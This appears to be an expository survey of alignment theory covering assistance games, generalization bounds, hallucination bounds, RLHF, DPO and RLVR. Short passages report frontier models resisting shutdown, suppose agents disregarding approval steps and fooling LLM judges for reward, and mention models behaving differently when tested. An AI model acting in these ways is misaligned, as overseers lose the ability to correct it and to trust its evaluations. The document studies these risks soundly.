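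AssistanceZero separates predicting the human's goal from acting on that prediction. It extends AlphaZero with a network that has four outputs: which action to take, how valuable the situation is, which block probably belongs in each position, and what the human will probably do next. A search then uses the last two to simulate possible futures. The third output is an explicit belief about what the human wants, and having such a belief is the first of the four assumptions behind the off-switch result.

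Training the assistants required a simulated human, so the researchers recorded five people over 18 sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. Models that simply maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly. The model that worked best for training assistants combined imitation with planning.

| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Actions by simulated human |
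|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Imitates a human builder ("pretraining") | 2.3% | 240 |
| Then fine-tuned on an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. With its help, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They were impressed that the assistant often removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two.

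This is good evidence that the framework can work beyond toy problems, but weaker evidence that it beats the way companies train language models. The fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine sessions with an expert, and the comparison didn't include an RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF raters would have had to compare single moves, such as a step left and a step up. The game also has no off switch. Responding to a removed block is a kind of deference, but the assistant never had a chance to prevent the correction.

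They also outline a version for language models. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would use the description to judge whether the assistant had finished. For coding, the goal could be a set of tests that the simulated user can't see. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and would get no reward for fooling the user. It could still get reward by fooling the judge, and the rubric experiments of 2026 suggest that it might learn to do this. The simulated user is also a model of human behaviour, which could be wrong in the way Carey described.

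*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) says that existing algorithms work well in practice, but that nobody has yet found one that provably learns to play assistance games optimally. It proposes methods for a subclass of these games in which the players communicate.

### An inequality for developers

The framework is also still taught. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* draws on both 2016 papers. Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), use the framework to explain that King Midas's genie should have checked whether the king really meant food as well. Van Roy adds that the field still needs scalable algorithms that learn about rewards while acting. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) covers corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and recommends a curriculum that presents assistance games as one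 controversial way to frame the whole alignment problem.

The inequality still seems to apply as a design principle, though for a different decision-maker. It holds for anyone, including the developer of a coding agent, who cares about $U$ and can leave a choice to someone who knows more about it. Renaming a variable resembles the second row of the first table, where asking adds almost nothing and is worse than not asking if the user is even slightly careless. Deleting a database resembles the third row, where asking is worthwhile even if the user is careless. Asking a user who approves everything adds nothing in either case, because the result is the same as acting without asking.

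A developer can apply this rule to a model trained by any method by blocking certain actions until the user approves them. But blocking actions doesn't give the model an incentive to cooperate. In the off-switch game, the robot keeps the switch working because the switch helps it achieve its objective. A model trained to finish tasks has no such incentive to comply with an approval step, and may disregard it as Carey's faulty robot disregarded the button. Schlatter and colleagues' work on shutdown resistance suggests that some frontier models already do something similar when a task is incomplete. The rule about when to ask therefore still applies despite the changes in training, but developers have to enforce it from outside the model, which the 2016 design was meant to make unnecessary.

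## Generalization bounds from statistical learning theory

A developer who lets an agent take some actions without approval needs to know how it will behave on requests that nobody has checked. Statistical learning theory, a branch of mathematics that took shape in the 1970s, studies when performance on known examples is good evidence of performance on new ones. Its central tool, the generalization bound, guarantees with high probability that a model's error on new data exceeds its error on the training data by no more than a given amount.

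### The simplest bound

Suppose developers choose a model from a finite set $H$ after looking at $n$ examples. The examples are independent draws from the same source as the future data, and each prediction is either right or wrong.

1. Take one model that the developers fixed before seeing any examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that its true error exceeds its error on the examples by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.
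2. Training picks a model because it did well on these particular examples, so luck may have influenced the choice. The guarantee therefore has to cover every model that training could have picked.
3. The chance that at least one of the $|H|$ models is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the separate chances, $|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.
4. Set this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$.

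With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits, so $|H| = 2^{112\text{ billion}}$ and $\ln|H|$ is about 78 billion. With a million labelled examples, the bound is about 197, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The table shows how many examples would bring the bound down to 0.1, with $\delta$ at 5%.

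| What training can choose | Bits | Independent examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one model, fixed in advance | 0 | 150 |
| An update that fits in a kilobyte | 8,000 | 280,000 |
| 7 billion parameters at 2 bits each | 14 billion | 490 billion |
| 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each | 112 billion | 3.9 trillion |

Ordinary test sets work because developers finish training before they draw the test problems. The model is already fixed by then, so 150 examples are enough. Most later repairs to the theory either reduce the number of bits or find more examples to count.

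For infinite sets of models, the theory replaces $\ln|H|$ with a measure of capacity, which is roughly how flexibly the set can fit arbitrary labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the central theorem, that a set has uniform convergence if and only if its capacity is finite. Uniform convergence means that enough examples will bring the training error of every model in the set close to its true error at the same time, whatever the source of the data. The number of parameters isn't always a good guide to capacity (the sine curves $\sin \alpha x$ have one parameter and infinite capacity), but the capacity of neural networks does grow with the number of weights.

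### Networks that fit random labels

This theory already failed to explain how well neural networks generalize before modern chatbots existed. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Without any of the usual methods for preventing overfitting, it labelled every training picture correctly and 85.75% of new ones. When they trained the same network in the same way on random labels, it again matched every training label, but it labelled only 9.78% of new pictures correctly, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a network fit random labels for about a million training pictures in 1,000 categories with 95.20% accuracy.

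The usual measures of capacity depend on the networks and perhaps on the images, but not on the labels, so the same bound has to cover both the run with random labels and the run with real labels. The bound must be at least 90 points to hold for random labels, which makes it useless for real labels, where the gap was about 14 points.

One response was to look for bounds that use properties of the trained network, such as how far its weights had moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two such bounds on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. With ten times as much data, the networks' test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds rose by a factor of almost 5. The weights moved further when there was more to fit, and the bounds counted that movement as extra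 complexity. (Training in larger batches made the problem less severe.)

Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that in some settings no bound of this type can work. They constructed learning problems in which gradient descent reliably finds a classifier with a test error below some small $\epsilon$. Even if $H$ contains only the classifiers that training would pick, the best possible uniform bound on the gap is still close to $1-\epsilon$. This is because, for a typical training set, there is some other data from which training would have produced a classifier that is right about almost all new examples but wrong about almost all the examples in this set. Training on this set wouldn't produce that classifier, but a uniform bound has to cover it anyway. Their result concerns constructed examples and doesn't rule out uniform convergence when developers explicitly penalize large weights, so the "may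 be unable" in the paper's title is appropriately cautious.

None of this refuted the older theorems, but their assumptions no longer described the networks people were training. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data requires limited capacity, but a network can do well on real pictures without such a guarantee.

### Paying for description length

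A more successful repair keeps the simple derivation but weights models unequally. Before seeing the data, the developers choose a prior $P$, which gives each model $h$ a share of the allowed failure probability. The shares sum to at most one, so the total failure probability is still at most $\delta$, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ replaces $\ln|H|$ in the bound. If a model's share is about $2^{-C}$, where $C$ is the number of bits in its compressed description, a network that compresses well gets a tight bound however many parameters it has. PAC-Bayes (probably approximately correct Bayes) bounds extend this to training that produces a distribution over models, where the penalty is the KL divergence of that distribution from the prior.

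The bound holds because only a few models can have short descriptions in any one code. It would hold just as well if the developers chose a strange code in which some complicated network had a short description, so it doesn't prove that simple models are more likely to be right. Sterkenburg and colleagues criticize recent explanations of deep learning for calling some property of a trained network "simplicity" without a theorem connecting that property to performance on new data. Compression bounds provide such a theorem, but they don't explain why training finds networks that compress well.

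Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first generalization bounds for language models that were better than guessing. They treated whole documents as the independent examples. A corpus contains far fewer documents than tokens, so they had to compress the model severely. They trained a version of GPT-2 in which only a small number of values could change. The bound guarantees that this model gets at most 96.41% of next tokens wrong, compared with 99.99% for guessing, but the model often wrote ungrammatical text. For an ordinary GPT-2, the bound was 70.76 bits per token, which is worse than the 15.62 for guessing.

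The next step was to count tokens instead of documents. Tokens in a document aren't independent, so *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the text before it. Counting 1.2 trillion tokens made it possible to bound the error of Meta's LLaMA2 models as released, apart from rounding their weights to 2 bits each. The 7-billion-parameter model gets at most 47.50% of next tokens wrong, and the 70-billion-parameter model at most 58.26%. The larger model has the weaker guarantee because the penalty grows with model size. By the simple formula, with 1.2 trillion tokens, the penalty is about 6 points for the smaller model's 14 billion bits and about 20 points for the larger model's 140 billion.

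The bound averages over the contexts in the dataset and resamples only the next token, so it doesn't cover other contexts. The LLaMA2 models that Meta fine-tuned for chat also had looser bounds than the base models, because fine-tuning made them worse at predicting ordinary text.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on the generalization gap that improves as models grow, because larger models' losses vary less from token to token and rounding their weights harms their performance less. The paper considers models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation. In a typical case, the bound is about 1.8 nats per token, compared with a training loss of about 2 and a loss of about 11 from random guessing. Many developers now train on more tokens per parameter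 than this, and that change tightens the bound further.

Other researchers save bits by describing something smaller than the weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the active features in a network. Its bound for Gemma-2B is 13.60 bits per token, compared with 17.97 for guessing and a measured loss of 6.43. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies its bound to the choice of a prompt for a fixed model.

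### A bound for reinforcement learning

All these bounds for network weights concern next-token prediction, but in July 2026 Zhu, Alur and Kang extended compression bounds to RLVR in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. A language model picks its tokens at random, so the same weights can earn different rewards on the same problem. Zhu, Alur and Kang therefore draw all the random numbers in advance. The problem, the random numbers and the weights then determine the response, so the earlier proof still applies.

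Only the bits of the update count towards the bound's penalty, because pretraining fixed everything else. Zhu and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-4B in the usual way, without a KL penalty, then distilled the result into a tiny update and rounded its values to five levels. The compressed model kept 84 to 97% of the accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above that of the original model and 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy. Without distillation, the guarantee was about 15 points worse.

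This is impressive, given that the simple formula gave 197 for a model of similar size. But the proof requires that the pretrained model didn't depend on the training problems. If Qwen's pretraining data included many of them, as an earlier Qwen model's data apparently included the MATH-500 benchmark, the guarantee wouldn't strictly hold. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed this much without a loss of reward.

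A developer who can draw fresh problems doesn't need compression bounds. In a second theorem, Zhu and colleagues show that the penalty for description length disappears when the test problems played no part in choosing the model. A thousand fresh problems then guarantee the accuracy to within about 4 percentage points, for a model of any size and any training method. Compression bounds are mainly useful for explaining why training generalizes at all, or for bounding accuracy when every available problem has been used in training.

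### Average error and rare failures

Even a perfect bound of this kind would not address most of the alignment problem, because it limits only average error on data like the training data. Alignment researchers worry more about rare behaviour and new situations.

If a model does something harmful in one response in a million, its average error changes by 0.0001 percentage points, which is too small to show up in a bound with a margin of 6 points. Direct testing is more efficient, but it would take about three million independent responses without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. Testers would also have to recognize any harmful response that came up.

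New situations are harder still. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin would have satisfied any generalization bound for levels like those it trained on. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that two networks can perform equally well on the training data, compute their answers in quite different ways, and behave differently elsewhere. It concludes that testing can't provide enough assurance for widely deployed, general systems.

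They also argue that training may prefer the wrong network even when the data favour the right one. Their argument uses singular learning theory, which studies how a Bayesian learner divides its belief among solutions. For large $n$, the learner prefers the solution with the smaller value of

$$n\ell + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss per example and $\lambda$ measures complexity. Suppose the intended solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a cruder one, but its $\lambda$ is higher by 10. The learner prefers the crude solution until $0.001n$ exceeds $10\ln n$, at about 117,000 examples.

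This is a possible mechanism rather than a forecast. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that ordinary training won't necessarily find the solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer. The formula also doesn't determine whether the misaligned solution is simpler. But the example shows that a model can reach low average loss without learning the intended solution.

Zhu and colleagues' second theorem holds for any source of fresh, labelled problems, so a developer can test any new situation they foresee. The difficulty is with situations that nobody thought to test.

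### A lower bound on hallucination

Learning theory can still tell us useful things about language models. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower bound on how often calibrated models make up certain kinds of facts, and the bound doesn't depend on the network's size or architecture.

They consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule could predict. The training data consist of $n$ independent documents with no errors, and each contains at most one such fact. The model is calibrated, which here means that statements to which it gives a certain probability really do turn up about that often in natural text. The argument has three steps:

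1. Some true facts are missing from the training data. A classic estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, says that the chance that the next document contains an unseen fact is close to the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once.
2. A calibrated model must give unseen statements roughly the total probability that they have in reality.
3. The model has no way to tell the unseen truths from plausible falsehoods, and there are far more falsehoods. Most of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

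In the simplest version, with probability at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts seen once. Suppose this is 20%, with a million documents and 100,000 plausible falsehoods for every truth. A perfectly calibrated model then hallucinates in at least $0.20 - 0.003 - 0.007 = 19\%$ of its statements of this type. If its miscalibration is 0.15, the bound drops to 4%.

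Kalai and Vempala note that their argument doesn't imply that a model must invent references to published articles, which usually appear in many places, or get arithmetic wrong. They also say that hallucination isn't inevitable, because later training can reduce it, though this makes calibration worse. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

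*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) explains why pretraining should produce calibrated models. If a model's high probabilities were systematically too high, scaling them down would reduce its training loss, so the loss wouldn't yet be at a minimum. A pretrained model that never errs must therefore be badly calibrated.

This leaves the question of why hallucinations persist after the later stages of training, and here the paper blames benchmarks. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that has a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points, while admitting ignorance is worth zero, so a model that always guesses gets the higher score. The proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold $t$ and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Guessing with a probability $p$ of being right then pays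 only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points.

The criticism applies to training as well as to benchmarks. The standard RLVR reward uses the same scoring rule, so it also favours guessing. An argument that began with pretraining has therefore become more relevant since 2023.

The exact form of the bound has held up less well than the idea behind it. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the fitted coefficients varied a good deal with the model and the data, so it relies on the qualitative relationship between hallucination, facts seen once and miscalibration. The version above also assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. According to *Innovation* (2026), a more general version without this assumption becomes vacuous once the number of training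 documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements divided by the number of true ones.

### Can anyone calculate how many unsafe responses to expect?

Another negative result applies learning theory directly to safety. In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) ask whether one could calculate in advance how many mistakes a model will make when responding to a forbidden request.

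Spelda and Stritecky treat the response as a prediction game. At each token, a learner predicts whether the token belongs to the safest possible response, and then finds out. The smallest number of mistakes that any learner can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses. This dimension is the depth of the deepest tree of yes-or-no questions in which every answer could go either way. Earlier work proved that, under a standard assumption about hard computational problems, no efficient algorithm can approximate this number to within a constant factor for every possible set. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that alignment can be unpredictable in this sense, and that attackers face the same obstacle.

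The underlying theorem is sound, but it doesn't support much pessimism about prediction because it concerns the hardest possible sets, and the actual set of safe responses might be much easier. The dimension also always has a crude upper limit, because a suitable learner can rule out at least half of the remaining candidates with each mistake. With a million safe responses, the dimension is at most 19. A developer who wants to know how often a model gives unsafe responses can sample some, without calculating the worst case for an ideal learner.

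The reassuring conclusion about attackers has the same weakness, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works, not a mistake bound. Spelda and Stritecky themselves describe automated searches that find such prompts, many of which also work on other models.

### Why the lower bound travelled further

The hallucination bound has survived several changes in training partly because its main condition, calibration, comes from the pretraining loss, and every training recipe since 2022 has started with pretraining. Later stages can break calibration, but because the theorem includes it as an explicit condition, a developer can measure whether it still holds.

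Independence from architecture is only part of the explanation, since compression bounds don't depend on the architecture or the training algorithm either. Whether a bound is upper or lower also matters. An upper bound on error must account for every model that could have looked good by luck, and larger networks increase the number of such models. A lower bound requires only that the data lack some piece of information, which a larger network can't supply. The information bounds of Marklund and colleagues and of Nayebi have the same advantage, but lower bounds like these support narrower conclusions. Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers only facts that hardly anyone wrote down, and a model can avoid its conclusion by declining to answer or looking the fact up.

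A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The developer must show that failures are rare, so a lower bound on the failure rate is little help. Zhu and colleagues' proposal for "verified specialization" comes close to what is needed. A company would train a model for one domain and obtain a guaranteed minimum accuracy before deploying it. They describe their own work as a first step towards this, and it concerns accuracy on database queries, which is quite different from safety. Any evidence that a developer has already used such a bound would be in the companies' own safety cases, not in the learning-theory literature.

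If a developer wanted to use a generalization bound in a safety case, the bound for a single fixed model would usually be the best choice. It requires only fresh test cases from the situations that matter and a reliable way to judge the responses. The developer would then have to argue separately that deployment will resemble the test, and that the model doesn't behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

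## Statistical guarantees for learning from human preferences

Generalization bounds aim to cover many training methods. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley instead modelled a single pipeline, RLHF as OpenAI had used it for InstructGPT, in enough detail to recommend changes to it. Their theory starts with people choosing which of two responses they prefer. Developers then have to infer a reward from those choices.

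### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual assumption, which dates from 1952, is that every response $y$ has a hidden reward $r(y)$, and that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

If the rewards are 2 and 1, people choose the better response 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises this to 88%. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from people's choices. If 80% of people prefer $a$, the gap is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves these percentages unchanged, so only the difference between rewards matters. Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed choices most probable.

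The Bradley-Terry model implies that if 73% of people prefer $a$ to $b$ and 73% prefer $b$ to $c$, then 88% prefer $a$ to $c$. A mixed group of raters can easily violate this. Suppose a third of them rank the responses $a, b, c$, a third $b, c, a$ and a third $c, a, b$. Then two thirds prefer $a$ to $b$, two thirds $b$ to $c$, and two thirds $c$ to $a$, which no set of rewards can reproduce.

### Why the plain estimate can fail

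Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume the Bradley–Terry model and a linear reward. A fixed function maps each response to $d$ numbers, called its features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. In a language model, the features would come from the pretrained network without its last layer.

The first result is that, with $n$ comparisons, the error in the $d$ fitted weights shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve it. However, this error is measured only along directions in which the compared responses differed. If no pair in the data differed in length, the estimated weight on length could be anything.

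An example with two responses shows how this can ruin a policy. Raters compare responses A and B with the same reference answer, whose reward is 0. A wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and B wins its only one. Suppose rewards must lie between $-2$ and 2.

| | True reward | Plain estimate | Lowest value the data don't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (600 wins in 1,000) | 0.4 | 0.41 | about 0.3 |
| B (1 win in 1) | −1 | 2 | −2 |

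The plain estimate for B is the highest value allowed, because that value makes B's one win most probable. A policy that maximizes the plain estimate therefore picks B, the worse response. The pessimistic rule ranks responses by the last column and picks A.

B had a 27% chance of winning its single comparison, so this mistake isn't rare, and comparing A more times doesn't prevent it. With ten responses like B, there is a 96% chance that at least one wins its only comparison. An optimizer that searches for the highest estimate will therefore usually find a response that won by luck. This is a statistical version of overoptimization, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao connect it to the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

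Their theorem uses four responses, with true rewards of $-0.9$, $-1$, 0 and 0.1. Raters compare the first two $n-1$ times, and compare the second with the third once. The plain policy's average loss stays above 0.1 however large $n$ is. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, even though raters never compare the fourth response, the best one, with anything. The fourth response differs from the third in the same feature that separates the first two, so the $n-1$ comparisons indirectly measure its advantage over the third.

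Pessimism can reject the better response. If B's true reward were 2, a pessimistic learner would still choose A and get 1.6 less reward. The guarantee therefore includes a coverage factor, which is small when the comparisons provide good information about the best response and can be very large otherwise.

The linear assumption was already doubtful for the pipeline being modeled, since OpenAI also trained the features when it fitted its reward model. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao could prove only a bound with an error that remains however many comparisons are collected. Developers also can't run the pessimistic method directly on a large network. Zhu et al. suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy among responses that the data cover.

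### Direct preference optimization

Four months later, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived an algorithm from the same ingredients. It starts from the RLHF objective, which is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$.

1. For a given prompt, define $\pi^*(y) = \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective then equals $\beta\ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.
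2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\ln Z$.
3. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. It uses only the difference between two rewards, so $\beta \ln Z$ cancels. This matters because computing $Z$ would require a sum over every possible response.
4. Replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and apply maximum likelihood. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

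$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Direct preference optimization trains the policy without a separate reward model. Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, giving more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues left out this weighting, training could cause the model to degenerate.

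The formula also shows how strongly $\beta$ affects the result. If 73% of people prefer one response to another, the reward gap is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by about 22,000, so it almost always chooses the preferred response over the other.

DPO is still a plain maximum-likelihood estimate, so it inherits the weakness that pessimism was meant to fix. If the data contain a single comparison between two responses, the loss keeps falling as the winner's relative probability grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. In practice developers stop training before it goes that far. (The decline in quality under direct preference methods, which the 2024 experiments measured, fits this.)

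With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue, and it was much simpler to run. Few results in alignment theory have affected frontier training so directly. Within fourteen months of the paper, Meta had used DPO to train Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024.

The move to reasoning models removed both conditions that the argument depended on. When a program checks the answer, developers observe the reward and don't need to infer it from comparisons. When they also set $\beta$ to zero, step 2 fails because the best policy gives all its probability to the responses with the highest reward, so nobody can recover the other rewards from it.

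### Coverage in best-of-n sampling

Coverage outlasted the preference pipeline. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how to choose a good response from a starting policy $\pi_0$ with an imperfect reward model, without any further training. To measure coverage of a better target policy $\pi^*$, they use

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

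If the target always gives one particular response, and the starting policy gives it 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. A larger $C$ means worse coverage. $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's responses.

They prove that every selection method falls short of the target by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ on some problem. A reward model can look accurate despite large errors on rare responses. An error of size 1 on a response that appears once in 10,000 times adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error, so a reward model with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ could contain such an error.

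Best-of-n sampling finds these errors as $n$ grows. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, its shortfall is at most about

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt n.$$

As the number of draws grows, the first term falls because the draws are more likely to include a good response, but the second rises because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 0.13 for 1,000 draws, 0.09 for about 3,400 and 0.32 for 100,000. An optimal method would reduce it to about 0.01. Best-of-n can match this rate only under the stricter condition that the target policy doesn't make any single response vastly more likely than the starting policy does.

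This derivation gives the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found by experiment, but the theorem describes the worst case. The harmful term in their fitted curve grew roughly with $\ln n$, far more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

Huang and colleagues also give a pessimistic method that reaches the optimal rate. It replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the $\chi^2$ divergence, which equals $\tfrac12(C-1)$ for the chosen policy and so penalizes poor coverage directly. Optimizing under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ raises the probability of a response with estimated reward 1 by a factor of 485 million relative to one with estimated reward 0. Under the $\chi^2$ penalty, no response's probability can rise by a factor of much more than 20. They cite earlier work proving that the KL version can miss the optimal guarantee whatever the value of $\beta$. So the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a policy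 near covered responses, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggested, but in the worst case it does so too weakly to give the optimal guarantee.

On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n but levelled off under the pessimistic method. A developer still has to choose $\beta$ without knowing $C$ or $\varepsilon$.

These theorems do not depend on how the starting policy or the reward model was trained. An exact checker is the case $\varepsilon = 0$. The harmful term then disappears, leaving only the number of draws needed to find a correct response.

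### Does RLVR add abilities?

The same question is central to a dispute about RLVR. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of $k$ attempts. The RLVR-trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts.

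In a made-up example, training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 80% of attempts but lowers it on a harder problem from 1% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 40%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%. The model can easily lose the ability to solve the harder problem because, at a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success to reinforce.

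Yue and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from individual problems. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition with enough attempts. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the untrained model's working on 25 very hard grade-school problems it sometimes got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24. They also found that the untrained model already gave high probability to the trained model's solutions.

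Two later measurements differ on what happens with many attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same crossover in a larger model, but *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) found that a small model improved with both few and many attempts.

| Model and problems | One attempt (%) | Many attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, training problems | 9.9 → 42.5 | 67.2 → 64.3 (256 attempts) |
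| The same model, new problems of the same kind | 10.2 → 28.3 | 69.1 → 63.9 (256) |
| *What Broke & Why*: Qwen3-14B | up 2.1 points | 66.7 → 63.3 (64) |
| Bangera and Gupta: OLMo-2-1B, grade-school problems | 58.0 → 61.3 | 94.5 → 96.9 (256) |

Bangera and Gupta still conclude that RLVR only brings out abilities a model already has, because the model could solve 94.5% of the problems before RLVR. They also trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the network's internal activity, and these worked about equally well at all 13 checkpoints. This stability supports their interpretation for this model, but the rise in coverage is evidence against the view that RLVR must narrow it.

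A fall in the total number of problems a model can solve may hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some the model could not solve at first, even in 256 attempts, became solvable, while a larger number stopped being solvable. Restricting updates to problems where the model had initially failed all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on difficult benchmarks. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) also reports changes in both directions, with GRPO losing 6.3% of the problems that the untrained model could solve and gaining 5.4%. The paper treats this as erosion, but the 5.4% gain is hard to reconcile with the claim that training adds nothing.

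Some of this movement must be due to chance. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has only a 54% probability of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), so the problem could easily switch from solvable to unsolvable between two tests of the same model.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes a different objection. It counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and argues that RLVR does improve reasoning by this measure. Yue and colleagues read solutions to check the reasoning, which limits how far correct answers reached through faulty reasoning can explain their results, but they checked only a few dozen problems.

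Part of the disagreement is about what counts as adding an ability. A language model gives every response some probability, so with enough attempts even random typing would solve any problem, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. If training raises a success rate from one in a million to one in ten, "making success more likely" and "adding an ability" describe the same change. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, in these runs, most of the improvement came from problems the model could already sometimes solve. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the runs were short by the standards of frontier laboratories, so the results don't establish a limit on what longer training could achieve. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger runs and agents that interact with an environment might go further.

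In their experiments, a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so penalizing drift from the starting policy didn't preserve coverage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training mostly harms performance on problems the model rarely solves, and proposes holding the model near its original behaviour only on those problems.

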